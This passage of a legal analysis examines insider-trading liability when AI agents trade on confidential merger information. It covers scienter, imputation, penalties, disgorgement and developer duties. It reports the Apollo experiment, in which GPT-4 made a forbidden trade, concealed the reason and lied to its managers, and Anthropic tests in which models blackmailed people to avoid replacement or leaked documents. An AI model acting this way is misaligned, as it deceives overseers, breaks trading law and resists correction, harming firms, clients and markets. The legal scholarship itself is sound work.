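Variant C resembles an experiment published in 2023 by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization. As Manabat describes it, OpenAI's GPT-4 played a trading agent that managed a portfolio for a financial firm. It could look up stocks, place trades, reason in writing about its next steps, and send messages to colleagues.

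The researchers then put the agent under pressure. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results. The agent searched for promising trades with low or medium risk and found none. Another employee forecast a general downturn in the next quarter. Finally, a colleague sent a tip about an event such as an unannounced merger and told the agent that trading on it was not allowed.

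GPT-4 sometimes made the trade anyway. In its written reasoning, it usually acknowledged that the trade was unethical and illegal, then weighed the risks and justified going ahead. Afterwards it hid the real reason for the trade from the people it reported to, and when later asked directly whether it had used inside information, it did not always answer truthfully.

The experiment shows that such behavior is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it would occur in a real firm. The researchers designed the pressures to produce misbehavior, and the results were still inconsistent. They also had an advantage over a compliance officer, because they had planted the tip and knew which stock to watch. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

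The newer evidence Manabat discusses does not involve trading. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models, each acting as an email agent at a fictional company. Some models learned that the company planned to replace them, and others had goals that conflicted with the company's new direction. In one scenario, most models resorted to blackmail at high rates. In another, many at least sometimes leaked confidential documents to a competitor, which is close to what a tipper does. Anthropic wrote the prompts to suggest that a model could protect its goals only by misbehaving. Manabat, writing in 2026, knew of no real case of insider trading by a misaligned AI system.

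These results matter legally because, after 2023, a bank could hardly claim that nobody had imagined an agent disobeying an order not to trade. They don't show how often a current agent would do so in ordinary use.

### What the agent's written reasoning proves

Suppose the log in variant C contains a passage similar to GPT-4's, in which the agent writes that the merger is secret and that it is not allowed to trade, then decides that the fund needs the profit. If a human trader had written this in his diary, it would come close to proving his intent.

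The passage proves less when software wrote it than when a person did. It shows that the merger plan was in the text the agent was working from when it placed the order, which is strong evidence under the use standard. But the defendant is the bank, and the passage does not show that anyone there knew what the agent was about to do. A program's statement that a trade is illegal is evidence of a person's awareness only if that person read it.

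It therefore matters when someone reads the log. Suppose the agent buys its 20,000 shares in two equal lots and a manager reads the log after the first. If he lets the second go through, he has allowed a purchase of 10,000 shares, with a profit of $130,000, while aware of the merger. If he stops the agent and sells the first lot only after the announcement, he has made no trade while the plan was secret.

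An agent's log may not accurately explain why it traded. In the Apollo experiment, GPT-4 mentioned the tip in its reasoning but concealed it in its report, so anyone who saw only the report would have been misled. The reasoning is also generated text and may omit something that influenced the trade. A log that never mentions the merger is therefore weak evidence that the merger played no part. Rerunning the decision without the merger plan would be more informative.

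### Secrets absorbed in training

A model can also contain information that it never has to look up. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Suppose the bank trains its trading model on ten years of its own deal files, including the plan for the $50 merger, and the model then buys the target's shares. The logs would not show the model opening the plan.

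The SEC has not yet brought a case on the theory that a firm trades on material nonpublic information (MNPI) by relying on a model trained on it. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* identifies three difficulties with such a case. A model keeps no record of which documents influenced a particular output, so it is hard to show that MNPI did. A model can retain patterns from confidential data for months, even after the data is out of date. And a model that never received inside information may reach equally valuable conclusions.

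Much would depend on what the model had learned. If it learned from the files that certain types of companies usually sell at a premium of about 40%, that is general knowledge, much like a veteran banker's experience. Such knowledge is unlikely to be material to the shares of any one company, although training on the files might breach a client's contract. If the model instead gives the target an unusually high chance of a takeover because the plan was in its training data, it has learned the secret itself. An expert could look for this by training a second model without the file containing the plan and comparing the two, but this would be expensive.

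A court could more easily examine the decision to train on those files. Deals that have already closed are mostly public, so a bank that wants its model to learn from experience can leave out the pending ones. A person who knowingly included them may never have read the merger plan, and so may not have been aware of its contents, but he knew that the trading model had access to secrets about companies whose shares it could buy.

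Gesmer Updegrove mentions a more ambitious theory, under which training a model on MNPI would itself be a misuse. That theory is hard to reconcile with *O'Hagan*, under which the fraud occurs when the trade is made.

### Asking an AI for another reason to buy

The opposite problem arises when a person has inside information and the software does not. Axelrod and Engelmyer imagine someone who receives inside information about a company, then asks an AI system about its stock and gets a detailed analysis in favor of buying. If the government charges him, he says he traded on the analysis. They think this defense could create reasonable doubt.

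People invented such excuses long before AI. Ross Frankel, Teicher's codefendant, was a research analyst who bought options on American Brands after a tip. When the SEC began asking questions, he rehearsed four reasons for the purchase with a colleague, including that his father had once owned the stock and that tobacco lawsuits had left it undervalued. A jury convicted him of securities fraud, perjury and obstruction of justice. An AI system can write a better-researched version of Frankel's four reasons in a minute, before the trade. Axelrod and Engelmyer acknowledge that a trader could have used Google searches for the same purpose ten years ago, but AI makes it much easier to build a coherent case.

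Under the awareness standard, the analysis is nearly useless as a defense, because the trader knew the secret when he bought. It could help him under the use standard, but less than it might seem. Suppose a banker working on the $50 merger asks an assistant about the target and buys 5,000 shares the same afternoon. In an SEC case under *Adler*, his knowledge of the merger raises a strong inference that he used it. The analysis may explain why the target was a good investment at $35, but not why he asked about that company on that day. His chat history records when he asked and how he worded the question, and a request for reasons to buy looks much worse than a request for an opinion. He would be in a stronger position if he had asked the same question about thirty companies every month for years.

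Axelrod and Engelmyer also suggest a defense based on the mosaic theory, which protects research pieced together from small facts. The trader would say that he had a few tidbits and the AI system combined them with public data. This works only if the tidbits were immaterial. Teicher described his business as combining public information with rumors and immaterial tidbits, and the Second Circuit replied that a trader who knows one piece is material cannot treat it as irrelevant to the whole. Whitman, Raj Rajaratnam and Rajat Gupta also tried the mosaic defense and failed. In the case of the bank's agent, the merger price would remain material no matter how much satellite imagery or card-spending data the agent combined it with.

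### Intent, recklessness and deliberate ignorance

Even if the bank traded on the basis of the plan, the government must still prove scienter, both in the SEC's civil cases under Rule 10b-5 and in criminal prosecutions. When the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, it said the awareness standard did not change this requirement.

Most courts accept recklessness in place of intent, but only if the defendant departed in an extreme way from ordinary care and either knew of the danger of misleading someone or must have known because it was so obvious. A Department of Justice brief quotes the standard one trial court applied to a tippee, who was liable if he "knows or is reckless in not knowing" that he was trading on misappropriated information.

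Under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, also called willful blindness, a defendant who believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it cannot rely on his ignorance. Suppose the fund's manager notices that the agent keeps buying shares in companies shortly before takeovers, and turns off the feature that records its reasons. A jury could treat him as if he had seen the merger plan, even though he had not. A manager who never thought to read the logs has been negligent at most.

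Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that AI systems undermine legal tests of intent. Courts infer what people intended from their testimony, emails and memos. Some AI systems reach decisions in ways that even their makers cannot explain, so a court can learn little about the system's reasons. The court can also infer little about the intent of the people who deployed the system, because they may not have foreseen what it would do. Bathaee thinks this is a particular problem for tests that examine a person's reasons for acting, as the use standard does.

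In an article on Mondaq, Peterson and Nolette reach a similar conclusion about criminal law. In one example, a small trading firm programs its agent to obey the securities laws, not knowing that its training material includes an outdated statute. The agent concludes that spoofing, placing orders with the intent to cancel them, is legal, and does it on a large scale. No employee acted knowingly or willfully. The firm is also hard to convict, because a company's criminal intent normally has to come from particular employees. They expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes that require only negligence, and suggest that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes.

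Civil law would help less against insider trading by an AI agent than against a hospital's AI agent that submits inflated bills. An SEC case has a lower burden of proof than a prosecution, but Rule 10b-5 does not cover negligence even in a civil case.

However, an opaque system causes fewer problems in the bank example than in the spoofing example. In the spoofing example, the trading firm did not know that its agent had learned the wrong law. The bank decided which confidential files its agent could read and which account it could trade, and its employees can testify about both decisions. In variant A, the government can rely on what employees knew about the agent's access, the same evidence that would show whether the bank deceived the bidder. It does not need to explain how the model arrived at its order. An honest mistake about that access is not scienter, even if a competent engineer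 would have found the fault in an hour.

In variant B, the fund's manager had no reason to suspect that the agent had another customer's confidential information. Unless he ignored some warning, he was neither aware nor reckless, and examining the model would not change that.

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Where AI only assists a human decision, the existing tests for intent should mostly work. Where it acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent the system is, what limits its creators or users set, and how closely they monitored it. Bathaee rejects strict liability, which would hold firms liable regardless of fault, arguing that people cannot take precautions against results they cannot foresee. That objection is weaker for the bank, which could easily foresee that an agent with a merger plan and a trading account might trade on the plan.

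The scale would change the outcome most in variant C, where the bank's only limit was an order not to trade and no human reviewed the purchases. On Bathaee's approach, the lack of supervision could count toward liability. Under current law it would probably be negligence, unless the government could show that someone at the bank knew the agent might disobey the order, for instance because it had already done so in a test.

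## When the firm that deploys the agent answers for its trades

A firm can be liable for insider trading as the trader itself, in which case the government has to prove the firm's own state of mind. It can also be liable for a violation by someone else, as employers often are for their employees. When a human trader misuses a secret, the government can hold his employer responsible because he both made the trade and had the guilty mind. An AI agent can make the trade, but the law does not treat it as a person, so it cannot commit a violation for the firm to answer for. The government therefore has to treat the agent's purchase as the firm's and look for intent among the people who worked with the agent.

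### The agent's order as the firm's own trade

The bank can hardly deny that it placed the order. Rule 10b-5 covers a person who acts "directly or indirectly", and in variant A the bank manages the fund's account, so an order from its software is the bank's order, just as one typed by an employee would be. It does not matter that the fund owned the shares, because Gintel violated the rule in *Cady, Roberts* even though he was selling mostly for customers.

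The same is true in variant C. If software is equipment, as DeMott argues, the bank cannot defend itself by claiming that the agent acted outside the scope of its employment. The instruction not to trade may show what the bank intended, but the purchase is still the bank's act.

This approach has a drawback for the government, however. Equipment has no knowledge or intent, so both must come from people, and the people in a large bank each know different things.

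### What a company knows

Agency law handles knowledge of simple facts well. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal has notice of a fact that its legal agent knows, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Lawyers call this imputation. The bankers who advise the bidder know about the merger, which is the subject of their work, so the law treats the bank as knowing about it too, even if nobody on the fund's side has heard of it. Firms therefore need the defense in Rule 10b5-1(c)(2) for investment decisions by individuals who were unaware of the information.

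Under section 5.03, an agent in law's knowledge of a fact is not imputed to the principal if the agent owes someone else a duty not to reveal it. Chopra and White propose treating software as an agent in law. In variant B, the software would work for both the bank and the fund, and it would owe the bank a duty not to tell the fund about the merger. Its knowledge of the merger would therefore not be imputed to the fund, so the proposal would fail in the variant where the government most needs imputation.

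Under the adverse-interest exception in section 5.04, a principal does not have notice of what a legal agent knows if that agent is acting against the principal and intends to serve only himself or a third party. For example, a banker might secretly buy the target's shares for his own account. In variant C, the bank might argue that its disobedient software was acting against it in the same way. Even if a court accepted that software can have an adverse interest, the argument would be weak, because the agent was trying to make money for the bank's own client. The bank also loses the exception if it knowingly keeps a benefit. If it takes 20% of the fund's profits as a management fee, it has earned $52,000 from the trade, and it cannot use the exception if it keeps that money after learning how the agent made it.

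Imputation is less useful for proving intent. Suppose that in variant A the bankers know about the merger but not that the agent also trades. The engineer who connected the agent to the deal files and the fund's account knows that it trades, but not that the files describe a pending merger. The compliance officer knows that the bank promised the bidder to use the plan only for the deal. Together they know every fact that would make the purchase a fraud, but none of them knows enough to recognize it as one. Under the theory of collective scienter, a court would add up what they know and treat the total as the bank's state of mind.

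The best authority for adding together what different employees know is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. The First Circuit approved, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing up a task so that no employee sees the whole. But the crime also required willfulness, and the court found it in evidence that the bank was indifferent to its reporting duties, not by adding up its employees' innocent mental states.

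Courts have been more cautious in securities fraud cases. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a case about misleading corporate statements, the Fifth Circuit looked to the state of mind of the officials who made or issued the statement and refused to pool the knowledge of the company's employees. The Seventh Circuit was slightly less strict in a 2008 case against Tellabs, a telecommunications equipment maker. It imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. A court could infer that someone senior knew the truth, because a company would not make so dramatic an announcement without senior approval. This reasoning does not help with the bank's order, because a $700,000 purchase at a large bank does not need senior approval, though a $700 million purchase of the target's shares would.

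The Sixth Circuit took a middle position in *In re Omnicare* (2014). It counts the state of mind of whoever made the statement, anyone who authorized, approved or supplied information for it, and senior managers who ratified or recklessly tolerated it. A court applying the same approach to a trade would look at the engineer who set the agent's permissions, whoever approved the arrangement, and any manager who ignored warnings about it.

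Michael and colleagues arrive at a similar list of people without relying on *Omnicare*. They accept that a firm does not automatically inherit everything its employees know, but they think a court may attribute to it the knowledge of employees acting within their responsibilities, particularly those who handle data ingestion, model development, compliance approval, portfolio management, trading or surveillance. The SEC could argue, for example, that an employee who knowingly gives a trading model access to confidential MNPI has the relevant knowledge. In variant A, this argument would work if the engineer knew the files contained pending deals. In variant C, it would work only if the surveillance staff had seen the agent break the rule before, because the people who wrote the instruction were trying to prevent the trade.

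### Answering for somebody else's wrong

Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of his employment, which can include acts the employer has forbidden. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, disobeyed his manager by threatening to take business away from a supplier that would not contribute to an association promoting the city. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's antitrust conviction, because he had been acting for the hotel.

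Suppose the bank in variant C had employed a human trader and told him not to trade on the merger, but he bought the shares for the fund anyway. He would have violated Rule 10b-5, and under the reasoning in *Hilton* the bank would answer for his purchase despite its instruction. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question apply respondeat superior to securities fraud, although defendants argue that a 1994 Supreme Court decision narrowing Section 10(b) undermines this. If software makes the same trade against the same instruction, the bank is in a better legal position because there is no employee whose violation can be attributed to it.

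Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act makes anyone who controls "any person liable" under the Act liable to the same extent, unless the controller acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Both the SEC and private plaintiffs can use it. The bank controls its agent, in the ordinary sense, more completely than it controls any employee. But the agent is not a person and is not liable for anything, so section 20(a) does not make the bank liable for the agent's trades. Section 20(b) forbids doing through "any other person" what would be unlawful to do oneself. It does not apply for the same reason, though the SEC hardly needs it because Rule 10b-5 already covers indirect trading.

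In 1988, Congress wrote a separate penalty provision for insider trading, section 21A (*Civil penalties for insider trading*). The person who committed the violation can owe up to three times the profit gained or loss avoided. Anyone who controlled that person can owe up to the same amount or $1 million, whichever is greater. Nobody owes a penalty "solely by reason of employing" a violator, so respondeat superior is not enough. The SEC must show that the controlling person knew or recklessly disregarded that the violator was likely to trade illegally, and failed to take appropriate steps to prevent it. Or it can show that the controlling person knowingly or recklessly failed to maintain the policies that sections 15(g) and 204A require of brokers and advisers, and that this failure substantially contributed to the violation. The broader liability under section 20(a) does not apply to these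 penalties.

The $1 million figure rises with inflation, and the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) lists it as $2,626,135. According to the SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026), that amount still applies in 2026 because the government shutdown in late 2025 prevented officials from collecting the October price data needed for the annual adjustment.

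On a profit of $260,000, the maximum penalty for the bank as the trader is therefore $780,000. If a human trader made the same purchase and his supervisors recklessly ignored the signs, he could owe up to $780,000, and the bank could owe up to $2,626,135 as the person who controlled him. With equally reckless supervisors, the bank's maximum penalty is less than a third as large if it used software. The difference disappears once the profit reaches about $875,000, because three times the profit then exceeds $2,626,135. At a profit of $13 a share, that would take a purchase of roughly 67,000 shares.

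The SEC could try to reach the higher amount by charging an employee as the violator and the bank as his controller. In variant A, the obvious candidate is the engineer who connected the agent to the deal files. The SEC would have to prove that he intended or recklessly risked an illegal trade, and that the bank knew or recklessly ignored that he was likely to cause one. That seems like a lot to prove for a difference of less than $2 million.

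Section 21A measures profit by the market price a reasonable period after the news becomes public, not by what the trader eventually receives. If the fund had kept its shares until the merger closed and collected $50 for each, it would have made $300,000, but its profit for penalty purposes would still be $260,000, assuming the price settled at $48 after the announcement.

### Finding intent in code

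Courts have already had to decide what someone intended when a program did the trading. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld the first US criminal conviction for spoofing. Michael Coscia ran a trading firm and in 2011 commissioned two programs to trade futures. A program placed a small order that Coscia wanted to fill, for example to sell at slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy, which made demand look strong and moved the price toward his small order. Once the small order filled, the program canceled the large ones and repeated the process in reverse. Each round took less than a second, and he made about $1.4 million in a few months.

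Coscia argued that canceling orders is normal, and for most electronic traders it is. The court relied on the design of his programs, which canceled the large orders after a fraction of a second or as soon as any part of one filled. That design makes sense only if he didn't want the large orders to fill. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders filled but only 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

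In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades by a program that nobody had designed to do anything wrong. B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's price data, and the exchange ran out of ordinary orders. Quoine's system then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had traded on borrowed money. The only offers left to match them were B2C2's, at a fallback price about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

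Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. Since only machines were involved at the time, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had included the fallback price in case the data failed, but he had not expected to profit from anyone's mistake, so the trades stood. Lord Mance dissented, saying the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

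Both decisions assume that the person who wrote the program had settled in advance what it would do. The Singapore court made this explicit by limiting its rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The programmer of a learning system may not settle its behavior in advance. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, describes experiments in which he and his coauthors trained trading algorithms in a simulated market, with profit as the only goal. The algorithms also held a contract whose value depended on the average price of trades in that market. Under two different training methods, they learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the average price, and earned more on the contract than they lost on the trades. A human who did this on purpose would probably be guilty of manipulation, but no human had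 chosen the strategy. Most of the other traders gained from the algorithms' losing trades, so they had no reason to complain.

The majority's test in *Quoine* would probably clear the bank in variant C. The employee who wrote the agent's instructions told it not to use the merger plan, and the engineers who trained the underlying model, perhaps a year earlier at another company, knew nothing about the merger. Lord Mance's question suits the case better, since any banker who saw the order for 20,000 target shares would have known something was wrong. But he was deciding whether to undo a contract, which doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest. It would be a large step to convict a bank of fraud because of what its employees would have thought if they had seen the order.

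*Coscia* is more useful in variant A, where a jury can ask why the bank gave a program that trades shares access to files on pending deals. If the agent needed the deal files only for its work for the bidder, and the fund's account only for its work for the fund, the bank may have used one agent because it was cheaper than two. If the engineers had built a tool that fed the deal files to the agent whenever it chose investments, there would be few innocent explanations. General-purpose agents make intent harder to infer, because nearly every permission they have serves some legitimate task.

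### Changing the test

Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, calls the resulting gap "the vanishing defendant" in a series of five articles for Law360 in June and July 2026. According to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he argues that securities law depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why", and that this is often impossible when software pursues a goal for a long time without human direction at each step. His description is only partly accurate in variant A. The agent chose the trade, but identifiable people gave it the files and the account, and the SEC can question them. The description is nearly accurate in variant C, where the people involved tried to stop the trade.

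A white paper by Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay of Stanford's center for legal informatics tries to close the gap within existing law. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, explain that the two separate an entity's legal status from the question of how the law attributes conduct. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, so in their view a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a person. The responsibility would fall on developers, deployers or users. They propose five factors for deciding when to do this:

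- how far the system went beyond what a human directed
- how persistently it pursued its goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behavior is to explain or reconstruct
- where it operates, for example in a high-risk setting

In variant A, the factors give no clear result. The agent did roughly what the fund wanted by finding a profitable investment, and it met no obstacle. The case for intent is stronger in variant C, because the agent kept pursuing profit against a direct order. So the bank that tried to prevent the trade would be more exposed than the bank that did nothing, which seems backward. Reliance is also hard to apply, because the bidder trusted the bank and may not have known that the agent existed. Lee and colleagues point out that no court yet applies the factors as a test.

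Gervais and Nay's general point that autonomy should not be an excuse has had more success. Lee and colleagues note that a California law signed in October 2025 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the bidder sued the bank in California for breaking its promise, the bank could not simply blame the agent. But the law doesn't impose strict liability, and it cannot satisfy the scienter requirement in a federal fraud case.

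In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that because AI agents have no intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards. In practice, this means holding the people and companies that use them to those standards. The law could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. Under any of these, the bank would probably lose in variant A, since it was easy to foresee that an agent with access to the merger plan might use it. The outcome in variant C would depend on whether a written instruction was a sufficient precaution. After the Apollo experiment, it would be hard to argue that an instruction alone was enough.

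The proposal's weakness here is that it fits the statute poorly. Ayres and Balkin draw on areas such as copyright and defamation, where objective standards are common, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 10(b) requires intent and does not cover negligence. A court could move some way toward their view by treating the bank's disregard of a well-known risk as reckless. Going further would require Congress to change the law.

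According to Rauterberg, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, would have removed the scienter requirement for securities violations by an AI system unless the deployer took reasonable steps to prevent them. This is in effect a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the deployer. The bank in variant A took no such steps. In variant C it took one, and the outcome would depend on whether that step was reasonable. Congress had not passed the bill when its term ended in January 2025.

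Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, doubts that any liability standard works well for automated trading. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), she argues that intent is hard to find in algorithms that act on instructions written long before, and that negligence is hard to define when even careful firms make small errors that spread quickly. Strict liability would punish so many honest mistakes that it could drive useful traders away. Her argument is persuasive for a program that misprices shares for a few milliseconds, but less so for variant A, where a person made the wrong decision about access before any trading began and had plenty of time to reconsider.

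Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, also doubt that existing rules are adequate, but they want regulators to concentrate on AI developers and the data that goes into their systems. They note that financial regulators had issued guidance but had not set specific standards for developers or demanded access to source code, and they caution against relying on the industry to regulate itself. Rules on data would probably be the most effective answer to both variants, because an agent that cannot read the merger plan while it trades does not need an instruction to ignore it. But such rules work before the trade. Once the agent had bought the shares, a court would still need another basis for deciding whether the bank committed fraud.

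Hall wants Congress to legislate promptly instead of relying on the "trial-and-error enforcement approach we tried with crypto", as Davis Polk quotes him. Regulators do not seem likely to settle the matter. Manabat recounts that the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, withdrew them in June 2025, and has said that it will concentrate on traditional insider trading cases. Variant A is a possible reason for Congress to wait a little, because courts can decide cases about careless or deliberate access under present law, and a statute written before the first such case might address the wrong problem. Hall's argument is stronger for agents that disobey, because litigation over Rule 10b-5 cannot turn negligence into fraud.

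### Recovering the fund's profit

Even if nobody at the fund did anything wrong, the fund has $260,000 that came from the bidder's secret, or $208,000 after paying the bank's 20% fee. The SEC can sue someone it does not accuse of any violation, called a relief defendant, to recover money that came from another person's violation. It generally has to show that the relief defendant received such money and has no legitimate claim to it. The SEC has done this in insider trading cases, including its 2013 settlement of more than $600 million with the hedge fund firm where Mathew Martoma worked, in which it named affiliated entities as relief defendants.

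The fund would answer that it has a legitimate claim to the gains because it risked $700,000 of its own money. Courts have accepted similar arguments from people who earned the money, such as employees paid ordinary wages by a fraudulent company. But the fund's capital entitled it to the shares and to whatever they would have sold for on the market. It gave nothing for the use of the bidder's plan. Individual investors have a better argument if they withdrew their share of the gains months ago without knowing where the money came from.

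The remedy is disgorgement, an order to give up wrongful gains. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited it to net profits and required courts to award it for victims. Congress then amended the Exchange Act to expressly allow disgorgement against "the person who received" the unjust enrichment. This wording supports recovering the money from the fund and makes it harder to recover all of it from the bank. Before *Liu*, the Second Circuit ordered a portfolio manager, Joseph Contorinis, to pay back more than $7 million in profits that had gone to his fund and not to him. After these changes, the bank could argue that it owes only its $52,000 fee. That argument would not reduce the maximum penalty of $780,000, because the penalty under section 21A is based on the profit from the unlawful purchase, whoever received it.

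The fund also cannot avoid disgorgement by arguing that nobody lost money. In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the SEC sought more than $4.1 million in disgorgement from Ongkaruck Sripetch, who ran fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. He objected that the SEC had not proved that investors lost money. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the SEC does not need to prove this. Disgorgement takes away the wrongdoer's gain, and a person can be a victim if someone interfered with his legal rights, even if he lost no money.

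One case Justice Gorsuch relied on involved conduct quite close to the bank's. A coal company had the right to run a railroad across a man's land only to carry coal from a particular tract, but it carried other coal as well. The landowner admitted that this did him almost no harm, but the court still made the company pay for the benefit it had taken. Similarly, the bidder gave its bank the merger plan for one purpose, and the bank's agent used it for another.

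*Sripetch* leaves open whether the SEC can seek disgorgement for violations that invade no investor's legally protected interests, a possibility that worried business groups. The Court did not address this because Sripetch had not disputed that his victims' rights were violated. The question matters more to the bidder's bank than to most defendants. In variant A, the bank owed no duty to the investors who sold at $35, and its victim was the bidder, a client and only arguably an investor. Section 20A does let people who traded at the same time as an inside trader sue the violator, although it caps their total damages at the profit from the illegal trades, less whatever the violator must disgorge. The SEC could argue that this right to sue gives the sellers a protected interest.

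The Court also did not decide whether the SEC may keep the money for the Treasury when it cannot practically pay victims. Foley's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* says this question particularly affects insider trading cases, because their victims are normally impossible to identify. That is true of the sellers, but the bidder is easy to find. If courts treat the source of the information as the victim, the SEC could pay the bidder.

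Justice Thomas wrote in a concurrence that defendants should now have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks disgorgement. Foley thinks this makes little practical difference, since the SEC usually also seeks civil penalties, which already entitle the defendant to a jury. It may matter more to a relief defendant, from whom the SEC seeks no penalty.

All of this depends on proving that somebody broke the law. A relief defendant holds the proceeds of another person's violation, so if the SEC cannot show that anyone at the bank had the required intent, it has no claim on the fund. In variant C, the bank most likely pays no penalty and the fund keeps its profit, though the bidder might recover something by suing the bank for breach of contract or disloyalty under state law.

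## Whether the developer owes a duty

If neither the bank nor the fund had the intent that fraud requires, the developer is the only remaining company that might be liable for the trade. Its liability depends largely on whether it ever holds the secret. Some developers sell or license a model that customers run on their own computers. Others host the agent, so their servers store customers' documents and whatever the agent has saved from earlier work. A host may have promised to protect the bidder's plan, and it can commit misappropriation itself if it deceptively breaks that promise. A developer that only supplies the model never holds the secret, so the government would have to show that it helped someone else commit fraud.

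### What a host promises its customers

In variant B, the bank and the fund share only a developer, which hosts the agent for both. The bank's hosting contract is the most likely source of a duty. Rule 10b5-2 recognizes a duty of trust when someone agrees to keep information confidential, although the *Cuban* case left open whether such an agreement is enough on its own.

As with the bank's own promise to the bidder, much depends on what the confidentiality clause restricts. If the host may use the bank's documents only to serve the bank, it breaks the contract by letting them influence another customer's trades, even if nobody at the fund sees them. If the clause only forbids disclosure, the host can argue, like the bank, that buying shares discloses nothing.

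A license to use customers' data to improve the service can weaken the duty only to a limited extent. A bank that lets a host train future models on its documents, despite the risk that secrets end up in a model's weights, has not obviously agreed that another customer's agent may trade on the bank's confidential information about a pending merger. A court would have to decide what the bank and the host understood the license to mean.

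The contract may also describe the agent's memory, which can cover one user, a team or a whole organization, and the customer may be able to choose. If the bank turns on a memory that all its departments share, and the agent passes the merger plan from the deal team to the people who manage the fund, the host has done what its customer asked. That is a version of variant A, and the bank is responsible. The host's own promise matters when information passes between two customers.

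The SEC would have a simpler case if the developer falsely described how its system works than if it broke a promise of secrecy. In 2021 the SEC settled with App Annie, which collected confidential download and revenue figures from app makers and sold estimates of app performance to trading firms. According to the SEC, App Annie told the app makers that it would use their figures only after aggregating and anonymizing them, but its staff used the raw figures to adjust the estimates. It also assured the trading firms that it had controls against the misuse of inside information. The company and its co-founder paid more than $10 million without admitting or denying the findings.

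In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri sees the SEC's actions against such data providers as a move toward regulating information intermediaries as well as companies that issue shares, and wants the same approach for AI systems. The comparison with variant B is close if the host knew its promise of separate memories was false.

A host might also owe a duty that its contract never mentions. A legal agent owes its principal loyalty, and a court could find that the host became the bank's agent by taking over work that the bank's employees used to do. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The case concerns employment discrimination, where the statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and the ruling only let the claim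 continue. But being a software vendor was not enough to get the claim dismissed. A host whose system does much of the merger work similarly begins to resemble the consultants who can become temporary insiders of a client.

### A duty without a trade

Even if the host owes the bank a duty, the fund's account bought the shares. The order would be the host's own trade if the fund had hired the host to choose investments, just as the agent's order is the bank's in variant A. If the fund only rents the agent and sets the agent's goals, the order is the fund's.

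Section 20(b) of the Exchange Act, which bans acting through another person, might then help the government. A fund is a legal person, so the section could reach a host that acts through one, though it does not cover a bank that acts through software. Suppose the host's executives know that the agent carries banks' secrets into trading accounts, and they allow it because good returns attract more funds and the host takes a share of the profits. If the host used the bank's plan to buy the target's shares for itself, that would be misappropriation, so the government could argue that the host may not do the same through an unsuspecting fund.

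It is hard to prove what the executives knew. A company does not know what is in every document on its servers, and an engineer who opens the bank's files to repair a fault may learn about the merger without learning that the fund's agent can use that information. Unless someone at the host understood, or recklessly ignored, that secrets were reaching trading accounts, the host has broken its contract with the bank but has not deceived it.

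### Helping someone else commit fraud

A developer that sells a model outright never receives the bidder's plan. If the bank uses the model to commit fraud, the claim against the developer is that it aided the fraud.

Private plaintiffs cannot sue for aiding and abetting under Section 10(b). The U.S. Supreme Court held this, by five votes to four, in *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), where buyers of bonds alleged fraud in their sale and sued the bonds' trustee, a bank, for aiding and abetting it.

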